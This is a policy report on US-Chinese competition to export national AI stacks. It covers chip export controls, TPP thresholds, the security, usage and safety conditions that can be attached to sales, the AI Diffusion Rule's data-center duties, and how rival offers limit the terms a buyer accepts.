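# Safety consequences of competition to spread national AI stacks worldwide

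## AI stacks, the countries that export them and the controls on their sale

An AI stack is the set of layers needed to use artificial intelligence: chips, the data centers that house them, the cloud services that rent out their computing power, the models that run on them, and the applications that people use. Few countries can build every layer themselves, so most buy at least some from American or Chinese firms. Both governments now treat those sales as foreign policy.

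Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips used outside China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services there, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop leading models. Among Chinese companies, Huawei sells chips and cloud services, Alibaba sells cloud services and develops models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models for anyone to download. American and Chinese companies already compete in the same markets, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites Huawei's cloud business in Saudi Arabia and Alibaba's in Malaysia and the Philippines. *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, examines the inputs to a cutting-edge model (data, algorithms, chips and data centers) and finds a US monopoly only in the design of advanced chips, where US export controls have concentrated.

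### Models, weights and access

A model starts as a very large set of more or less random numbers. In training, a developer runs text, images and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the output is useful. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights onto chips and computing an answer to each request. A single request takes little compute, or computing power, but millions of users together need a great deal. Many chips can do both jobs, so a data center that a country builds to run chatbots for its hospitals may also be able to train a new model, if it has enough chips and fast enough links between them.

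A model's weights are stored as a file. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the file takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

Developers release models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner, and users send requests over a network. The developer can filter requests, monitor accounts for signs of misuse and close accounts. These measures, along with training the model to refuse dangerous requests, are the developer's safeguards. The second way is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Users need no account, can run the model where the developer can't see their requests, and can remove the refusals with some further training.

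### What a supplier can take back

Nvidia said in 2025 that it builds no remote off switch into its chips, so a seller who regrets a sale can only put pressure on the buyer through its future need for repairs, software support and, within a few years, newer chips. The US government has begun to use this leverage. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, published a rule on data centers that provide large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", as quoted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The threat applies to future shipments; six months earlier, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License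 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS had told law-abiding operators that they need not stop using or servicing the chips they already had, at least until further notice.

A data center stays in the host country, so the supplier's control over it depends on who runs it. An American cloud company that operates its own site abroad can shut out a customer, but a local firm that has bought the servers can keep using them without the supplier's approval. Even the American company has to take into account the host government, which controls the land and the power supply.

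Cloud services and hosted models are the easiest layers to withdraw, because the provider can close a customer's account and cut off access. Developers cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, even if they take down the original file. Closed weights that a developer stores in a foreign data center to serve nearby users fall between these cases, because the developer can delete its own copy but not one that a thief has already made.

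Applications depend on the layers of the stack beneath them. A tutoring program that sends its questions to a hosted American model stops working if the model's developer cuts off access. The same program would keep running with an open-weight Chinese model on a school's own server, which gives buyers a reason to prefer that version. The power to withdraw a service lets a supplier enforce its terms, but it also makes an adopting country (one that builds on another's stack) nervous about depending on that supplier.

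### How US export control works

BIS keeps a list of controlled items under its Export Administration Regulations. Advanced AI chips fall mostly under the number 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Before shipping a listed item, an exporter has to consider the destination, the recipient and the use, any of which can make a license necessary.

A license is permission that the exporter has to apply for. BIS and other agencies review the application under a stated policy, which often matters more than the license requirement itself. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance under case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided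 that the exporter certifies several things. The sales must not delay orders from US customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer has to screen who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they leave. Duties like these, which the buyer or seller must meet to get or keep permission, are called export conditions.

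Exporters can avoid separate license applications in two ways. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets anyone who meets its terms ship without applying. A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so suppliers can send it designated items under one general authorization. BIS opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS intended the change to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at the sites while cutting paperwork for exporters.

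The controls depend on the destination's country groups, which BIS lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and North Korea. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Group A:5 consists of friendly countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden, defines it as the countries eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, one of the most significant license exceptions, which covers many military and dual-use goods. A country can also be in groups D:1 or D:4, which reflect concerns about national security and missile technology respectively. Saudi Arabia is in D:4.

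AI chip exports to a country in group A:5 can still require a license. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from D:4 to A:5 but kept the license requirement for AI chips sent there, unless the recipient is the Emirati government or a company that BIS has approved by name (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

The current license requirements date from November 2026. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions for close partners. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a higher risk of diversion, the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country that may not receive them. Companies with headquarters in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without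 a license if the exporter files reports. Suppliers need a license to provide chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever that company operates. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023, and since then a Chinese firm has not been able to avoid the controls simply by opening a subsidiary in a friendlier country.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have extended license requirements worldwide and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models as well as chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and removed the control number for model weights.

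US controls also apply after an item leaves the country. Sending a controlled chip from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user within the same country, may also require a license. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. This matters for AI because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. The regulations disregard small amounts of US content in some foreign products, but exporters cannot rely on that allowance under the new rule on data centers, as Morrison Foerster explains.

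For years, US export controls did not cover the remote use of chips. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. It also reasoned that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its US server, as long as they could not download the program and received no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in another country even if selling it those chips required a license. The November 2026 rule restricts this practice by regulating the shipment of the chips. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of compute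 to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

BIS states that amount in total processing performance, or TPP, the measure behind its chip controls since the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For one chip the formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over the chip's processing units

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry usually counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

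An H200 performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. That is below the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of sales to China. The chip must also stay below a limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read from memory. The data center rule adds up the TPP of all the chips that serve the customers in question and sets the threshold at 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centers that work as one are counted together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

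### What the two governments want from the trade

President Trump set out the American aims in July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). He wants other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models in order to strengthen alliances and secure "continued technological dominance". He also wants to reduce the world's dependence on AI from adversaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "We want the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack" (quoted by CSET). The order created the American AI Exports Program, which offers federal backing for packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. However, the administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in *Promoting the Stack* by the think tank IAPS, calls for deals that meet "U.S.-approved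 security requirements and standards". When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it also paired the promotion of American technology worldwide with a promise to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.

The Chinese government describes its aims in terms of development. Three days after Trump signed his order, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai, and his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that promises poorer countries help with infrastructure and skills. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China's State Council called AI an international public good and backed open-source technology and cooperation on compute, data and training for specialists. The State Council did not speak of dominance, but a country that accepts the offer may well end up with Chinese cloud services and models.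 The commercial result could then look much like the one Washington wants for its own firms.

CSET argues that the Gulf deals could let the United States build technical safeguards and rules for responsible use into the infrastructure, but warns that without oversight and lasting leverage they could become American "in name only". A buyer with a second supplier can also refuse such terms more easily. Competition for these buyers could spread powerful AI with weaker protection than it would otherwise have, or it could give exporters a way to attach security, safety and usage conditions to what they sell.

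## Kinds of export condition and when a buyer will accept them

Exporters can attach four kinds of condition to a sale. Anti-diversion conditions govern the chips' location, security conditions the site's defenses, usage conditions the customers' activities, and safety conditions the models' behavior. Officials and analysts often call all four "security".

Anti-diversion conditions keep chips where the exporter sold them. The buyer may need American permission to move or resell them, and may have to report regularly on where they are. The exporter can also check their location remotely. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes a method that locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so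 a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Smugglers can take the chip offline, but that alerts the authorities. Faking a location may require extracting a secret key from every chip, which Burga thinks may be feasible only for a hostile state.

Security conditions protect the site and the model weights on its servers. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) propose that large data centers follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems and meet the standard that Washington sets for contractors who handle unclassified data. Kody McKinley, a US Army veteran, proposes stricter conditions in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). He would keep the weights of leading models in hardware-bound enclaves (sealed-off areas that the site's own staff cannot read) and let US auditors review a log of every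 access.

Usage conditions limit what customers may do with the compute, and sometimes who may be a customer. An exporter might forbid mass surveillance or weapons research. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely or doing military and intelligence work, but would let them buy ordinary cloud services because Chinese dependence on foreign clouds benefits the United States. A ban on Chinese customers also serves the same purpose as rules against chip diversion, because these customers can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China.

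Safety conditions cover the models trained or run at the site. They might require the operator to test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, keep filters switched on, and report serious incidents. The US government came closest to this with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. According to McKinley, the order called for information on certain foreign training runs and for reports on red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

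A deal can have strict rules against diversion without requiring any safety measures for AI models. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires a laboratory test that the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as a check on "performance and security", but the test applies only to the chips. The rule doesn't require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on them, so a Chinese company could meet every condition and still release a model without safeguards.

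America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* has the same gap. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants "security guarantees" for American exports: location checks on chips, identity checks on customers of data centers with the computing power of 1,000 or more H100s (the chip before the H200), and checks on what large data centers compute. All are meant to keep China out, but one of the techniques could also serve safety. Some chips can produce a cryptographic proof of which model they are running without revealing the user's task. The institute would use these proofs to confirm that a site runs American models, but an auditor could also use them to confirm that it runs only models that have passed a safety test.

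### The arguments for and against selling

People who fear that the contest will spread AI unsafely rely on four premises, which together make up the spreading argument:

1. Rival offers reduce what buyers will put up with.
2. Exporters then drop conditions to keep the sale.
3. Powerful chips, weights and training capacity reach places that protect them less well.
4. The result is worse than withholding the product.

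Supporters of exporting under terms make the conditions argument, which also has four:

1. Buyers need the product enough to accept terms.
2. The terms can address safety.
3. The exporter can see breaches and punish them.
4. If the exporter refuses to sell, buyers will turn to a less protected alternative.

McKinley's account of the Gulf in War on the Rocks supports the idea that buyers are less willing to put up with conditions and delays when they have another supplier. Under Executive Order 14110, large training jobs on American clouds faced possible new disclosures and reviews, while Huawei had a cloud region in Riyadh that could offer local hosting and firmer schedules. McKinley writes that procurement teams used the Huawei option to bargain with American providers over price and terms, and that some customers made Chinese platforms their practical first choice. He doesn't name these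 customers and says there was no documented wave of departures. By his account, the buyers mostly disliked the risk of delay, so an exporter might keep its conditions and lose fewer sales by reviewing applications faster.

Burga argues that refusing to export sends buyers elsewhere, and gives blanket bans as an example. A ban broad enough to catch smugglers also covers many countries that have done nothing wrong. Companies in those countries then look for non-American suppliers, and manufacturers have a reason to design American parts out of their products.

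Advocates of conditions say less about whether the terms can address safety. The America First Policy Institute argues that US standards will spread with US technology, but its main examples are technical, such as CUDA, the Nvidia software on which many AI programs depend. It also hopes to discourage the political censorship found in Chinese models. A country could adopt these standards and avoid such censorship without testing any models for dangerous abilities.

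Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to withhold future export licenses the strongest tool for punishing violations, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. McKinley suggests contracts that automatically reduce a buyer's compute if banned vendors or staff are found. He also warns that compliance that looks strict on paper can fail in practice, for instance when a site handles its encryption keys carelessly or a contractor brings back equipment from a restricted company.

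### How much a buyer will accept

A buyer compares an offer with the best thing it could do instead. Suppose it gives each option a value after subtracting the price. It will accept a set of conditions if:

cost of the conditions to the buyer ≤ value of this offer − value of the best alternative

If an American data center is worth 100 to a government and the best alternative is a rival's offer worth 70, the government could accept conditions that reduce the data center's value to it by up to 30. If the rival improves its offer to 90, that limit falls to 10, even though the American product hasn't changed. The best alternative might instead be another American offer, or waiting a year.

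The exporting country can widen the gap by making the rival's offer less attractive. If a buyer values a Chinese offer at 90 but expects to lose 10 through American displeasure, the offer is worth only 80 to it, and the gap grows to 20. US controls on chipmaking tools have a similar effect because they limit how many chips Huawei can make. The America First Policy Institute wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on China's most advanced AI chips.

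Subsidies also widen the gap by making the American offer more valuable. A cheap loan worth 15 raises that offer from 100 to 115, so a buyer with a rival offer worth 90 would accept conditions that reduce the American offer's value by up to 25. The institute proposes that two federal lenders reserve about $75 billion for AI exports, and Washington could use such money to make stricter terms acceptable. But if Beijing matches the loan, the gap returns to 10 and the buyer keeps the benefit of both subsidies.

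Competition between sellers from the same country can leave them no room to impose conditions. Suppose two American companies each offer a data center worth 100 to the buyer, and the Chinese offer is worth 70. If only one American company asks for a condition that lowers the value of its offer by 5, it loses the sale to the other. If the government requires the condition of both, the buyer's next best option is the Chinese offer, so conditions can lower the value by up to 30 before the buyer switches. This is a good reason for governments, rather than individual companies, to set the terms.

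Uneven government rules can cause the same problem. The America First Policy Institute complained that chip exports to the United Arab Emirates went through rigorous license reviews while most shipments to Malaysia, a hub for diversion to China, needed no license. A data center company could get the same chips on easier terms by building in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule narrowed that difference by extending license requirements to Malaysia.

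Even where there is plenty of room, the seller may prefer to use it for something other than safety. A safety condition that costs the buyer 20 earns the seller nothing. By dropping it, the seller can raise the price by up to 20 and still win the contract, while other people bear most of the harm if someone steals the weights or misuses a model. Governments face a similar temptation. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list concessions Washington could seek in exchange for chips, including limits on Huawei's 5G equipment, support at the United Nations and an end to joint military exercises with China. They warn against trading large numbers of chips for investment promises that may prove illusory. Each such demand leaves less room for safety conditions.

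Some conditions cost so little that sellers could keep them even under strong competition. The America First Policy Institute cites an estimate that software for checking the location of all relevant chips would cost as little as $1 million over several years. Removing Huawei's equipment from a national network would cost a buyer far more. Safety tests probably fall in between. The testing may be affordable, but a government that wants its own AI for independence may not want foreigners inspecting its models.

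Burga's proposal would reward buyers for choosing better-protected chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a license. He would have cut that limit to 200 in less trusted countries but kept the higher limit for chips with certified security features. This would give chip designers a reason to develop the features and buyers a reason to want them. He cites as a precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. All the major US cloud providers now offer storage that meets that standard. BIS has since rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but it could still use license terms to allow buyers more chips if the chips have these features.

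The arithmetic also shows a tension within each argument. The conditions argument requires the rival's product to be poor enough that buyers accept American terms, yet good enough that a buyer whom Washington refuses would get something dangerous from it. The spreading argument requires a rival strong enough to weaken the conditions but too weak to replace what the exporter withholds. With the rival at 20, an exporter could demand almost anything, but refusing to sell would also deny the buyer most of the capability. With the rival at 95, the buyer would accept almost no conditions, and refusing to sell would achieve little. The case for selling with conditions is strongest in between, at 70 for example, where the buyer will accept real terms but could get much of what it wants elsewhere.

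A buyer that accepts terms in 2026 will need new chips around 2030 and will decide then whether to keep complying. The threat to withhold those chips will be weaker if the buyer has a good alternative by that point. In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that American leverage was probably the greatest it would be for years. If they were right, strict terms are easier to win now than they will be to enforce later.

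### The Chinese alternative in late 2026

China's offer is weakest in chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centers for Egypt's government with 2,008 of its Ascend chips. The bid included 1,408 chips from its top 950 series for training and 600 for inference, some or all of which might be the older 910B. For typical training, the whole order would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers without a confirmed sale. In 2025 it had offered only its second-best chip because it could not make enough of the best one.

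The US State Department responded to Huawei's small bid by trying to assemble a rival one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Egypt soon announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center based on Nvidia technology (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). A site with that much power could run tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. Huawei's bid may still have helped Egypt get American attention and better terms.

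Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027, though The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) places the company behind Nvidia's top products. Supply is a harder problem, because the America First Policy Institute judges that China makes so few AI chips that every export comes at the expense of users at home. The gap between the American and Chinese offers therefore remains wide for a country that wants a very large data center, but a ministry that needs only a couple of thousand chips has a more realistic choice between them.

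Chinese cloud services have recently become a stronger option. On November 30, 2026, Huawei began selling overseas customers access to clusters of Ascend 950 chips, two months after it launched the service in China. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) relays Huawei's claims that the system can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. If it performs that well, it will suit customers who want to train models without owning the hardware. But the service depends on the same scarce chips and, after only a few days on sale abroad, has no record with foreign customers.

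Chinese models, by contrast, are already widely used. CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) reports that their share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, rose from less than 15% to over 54% in the year to September 2026. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so the figure probably overstates China's share among large organizations with long contracts. Still, North American companies including Airbnb and Shopify use Chinese models. In Africa, the phone maker Transsion has built DeepSeek and Alibaba models into its phones, and the America First Policy Institute estimates that over 40% of the continent's smartphone users now get Chinese AI by default. American models remain more capable, but Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project, a research group, told CNN that a cheap Chinese model may be more useful to developers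 in poorer countries than a slightly better one that needs a costly subscription and a foreign cloud.

An American developer has little room to put strict terms on its hosted models, because many customers can download a free substitute. A chip exporter has much more room. Buyers can also run Chinese models on Nvidia chips, so strict terms on American models may not change which models a country uses. A safety condition would be more effective if the exporter attached it to the chips and applied it to every model run at the site, regardless of who developed the model.

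Chinese suppliers disclose little about the conditions they set. Lee notes that the terms of many Chinese technology deals in the Gulf are secret, and that much of the work involves surveillance and smart cities. According to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026), Huawei's data centers in Egypt would support military and surveillance operations as well as a national population database. Huawei evidently did not rule out those uses, which an American usage condition might restrict. Developers of open-weight models can do little to enforce any usage terms in their licenses. Chinese models often refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square or Taiwanese independence, but users can remove those refusals along with those that protect the public.

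Buying Chinese technology also carries political risk. Adeli points out that the company that supplies the chips may also supply the software, maintenance and upgrades, which can leave a government dependent on it for years. In October 2025 Beijing showed that it will use such dependence by threatening to control products made anywhere in the world that contained Chinese rare earths, the metals that many electronics need. A careful buyer would value a Chinese offer somewhat less because of that risk, even if the contract contains no conditions.

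The conditions Malaysia will accept seem to vary from purchase to purchase. In September 2026 its government was leaning toward Huawei chips for a $494 million project to keep national data under its own control, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), but it had not announced a supplier. In November, days after BIS released its rule on remote access, Malaysia said that data centers in the country must comply with the US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centers there have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, about 200 times the budget of the government's project, and Huawei cannot supply chips on anything like that scale. The rules Malaysia accepted govern where the chips go and which companies use them, but leave the safety of the models to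 the operators and their customers.

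## The AI Diffusion Rule's security requirements for foreign data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, a week before President Biden left office. The rule was an attempt to put AI chip sales worldwide under one set of conditions. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country, but offered easier routes to buyers that accepted limits on quantity and, for large orders, security requirements. Companies would have had to comply from May 15, but BIS never enforced the rule.

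### Three groups of countries

The rule put 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, in the first group. Companies there could buy chips almost freely, but had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the third group, which included China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau.

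The second group was everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). It included India, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal.

For small orders, a buyer in the second group needed no license. It could import chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million each calendar year. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and so does the older H100, which gives:

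26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that its orders from all sellers stayed under the limit. BIS considered the limit far too low for training a leading model, and a rough calculation supports this. The rule treated a model as advanced if its training took at least 10^26 operations. At 40% of its peak speed, an H200 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,700 of them would need more than four and a half years to train such a model.

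Exporters could apply for a license for larger orders. BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country had used up a total quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H200s, for 2025 through 2027. After that, it would refuse. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could have its quota doubled, but BIS listed no such countries when it published the rule.

The largest buyers needed approval as validated end users, which the rule divided into two types. Universal validated end users were companies from the United States and the 18 allies. With a single approval, they could build in any country outside the third group, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.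 An American cloud company with a million H200s, for example, could put 250,000 of them in second-group countries but no more than 70,000 in any one, so it would have to build in at least four countries to use its full allowance.

National validated end users could come from any country outside the third group, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they operated. Their limit rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set it to keep each national user about 12 months behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

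| Route for a second-group buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Licenses, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National user, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National user, per country, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| National user, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

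Chips held by national validated end users did not count toward a country's quota, and several of these companies could operate in one country, so the rule set no firm ceiling on a country's total. A government could get far more than 50,000 chips if the companies that ran its data centers took on the duties of a validated end user.

### What an approved data center had to do

Those duties fill 19 paragraphs at the end of the rule and cover three of the four kinds of export condition. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the rule in plain text as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

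To prevent diversion, the operator had to agree on a secure shipping plan with the supplier before the chips arrived, inspect the delivery, and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days. Twice a year it had to report how many chips it had at each site. It had to keep records for five years and give BIS auditors access to them and to its buildings. An applicant for national status also had to explain how it would verify that the chips were still in the country. The rule gave the example of timing signals to nearby secure servers, the same method that Burga describes.

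A company could not become a validated end user if it was under Chinese ownership or influence, or if it had ties to foreign military organizations that BIS restricts. Operators had to report Chinese investments above 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. They also had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. The last requirement protected sites against tampering by a hostile supplier, but it also had a commercial effect, because it excluded companies that relied on Huawei's AI chips. It was probably among the hardest conditions for buyers of AI stacks to accept.

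For cybersecurity, the rule adopted the requirements of FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year that the site met them. Operators also had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems. For physical security, the server area could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed a plan to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

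Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting. The rule excluded anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a third-group country, and it called for extra checks on people who had worked for companies based there. Every operator needed a program to detect threats from its employees.

The rule added special protection for the weights of advanced closed models. The operator had to store them on machines that held no other organization's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through every connection to them. If a thief could copy the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed channel, such as one that only returns the model's answers. For a model whose weights take up a terabyte, the arithmetic is:

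1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

An ordinary home internet connection is many times faster, so the stricter requirement would have applied to nearly any useful link.

The rule devoted less text to how the chips could be used. Operators had to keep Chinese military and intelligence bodies off the chips and prevent uses that enable repression, such as unlawful surveillance, censorship and abusive collection of genetic data. National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers every six months. All validated end users needed BIS's permission to train an advanced closed model outside the allied countries, or to rent out chips for that purpose to a company from outside them. They could run such a model for customers without it.

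The rule set no safety conditions for the models that ran on the chips. An operator had to make sure that nobody used its chips to develop biological weapons, but it did not have to test whether a model running on them would help a user design one. It could have hosted an open-weight model with the refusals removed and still complied, as long as its customers kept to the permitted uses. It had to report missing chips and violations of the requirements, but not dangerous behavior by a model.

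In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed time for "the development of safety mitigations" among the benefits of a slower spread, but it relied on developers to use that time well. Its requirements covered details such as windows and guard patrols but did not include model testing. The Diffusion Rule is therefore weak support for the conditions argument, which assumes that export terms can address safety.

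### The control on closed model weights

The rule also made model weights a controlled export for the first time. Under a new export classification, 4E091, exporters needed a license to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS also claimed authority over foreign models trained on chips made with US technology. It would presumptively deny license applications for any recipient from outside the allied countries.

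American and allied companies could still store model weights in a second-group country without a license if the site met the rule's cybersecurity, physical security and personnel requirements. An American developer could therefore serve Malaysian users from a data center in Malaysia, but it could not transfer the weights to a Malaysian company. The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

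BIS reasoned that a single theft would be enough to cause lasting harm, since a terrorist group with a copy of a model's weights could use all of the model's abilities permanently. It also noted that having the weights makes safeguards easier to remove. The security requirements would therefore have protected safeguards that developers had already built in, though the rule required no new ones.

The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS knew of none at the time that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, because a thief would gain little from stealing them. That threshold would have risen each time anyone released a more capable open-weight model, so a Chinese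 developer could have loosened the American control by releasing one.

### The debate over the rule

BIS justified a worldwide requirement mainly by arguing that Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. If every sale needed a license or an exception, officials could see where the chips went and who used them.

The rule's uniform security requirements would have kept American sellers from undercutting each other on security, and Malaysia from attracting data centers with easier rules. In return for meeting the requirements, a buyer with National Verified End User status could have imported several times as many advanced chips as its whole country's license quota allowed.

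In July 2025 a group of senators asked the administration to keep the AI Diffusion Rule's "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They feared that foreign subsidies would draw America's AI infrastructure abroad.

Opposition to the rule began before BIS published it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden* (2025) reports that chip and AI executives expected it to hold back development, while EU officials feared that it would limit their access to chips. The quotas capped Nvidia's licensed sales in most countries. American cloud companies would have had to consider the 25% and 7% limits, as well as their customers' locations, when choosing sites. The rule also ranked second-group governments below their neighbors.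 A company in Berlin could buy as many chips as it wanted without meeting security requirements such as guard patrols, while one in Warsaw needed a license or national status to buy more than 1,700 a year.

Defenders of the rule could reply that its limits would not have affected most buyers. Huawei's 2026 bid in Egypt was equivalent to a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, and an American counteroffer would probably have fit within the small-order exception. That reply holds for a ministry's data center but not for Malaysia or the Gulf states, where companies planned sites large enough to reach the caps. These buyers' choice of AI stack matters most to both Washington and Beijing.

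The objections are much stronger against the caps than against the security duties. Caps don't protect a data center from theft, and a company that met the security requirements in all 19 paragraphs would still have been held to its cap. Caps do limit how much the United States loses if a government seizes the chips or turns toward China. But BIS could have raised or dropped them and kept the annual assessments, the staff vetting and the protection of model weights. That would have addressed the complaint about lost sales, though not the one about paperwork.

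BIS never enforced the duties, so there is no direct evidence of whether buyers would have accepted them. Chinese suppliers could not have filled a large order in 2025, which suggests that most big buyers would have. But the announcement that ended the rule came only four months after its publication, and during that time a new president might have changed it at any point. Buyers who disliked the terms had good reason to wait, so sales from those months are weak evidence of what buyers would have accepted.

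### Non-enforcement and rescission

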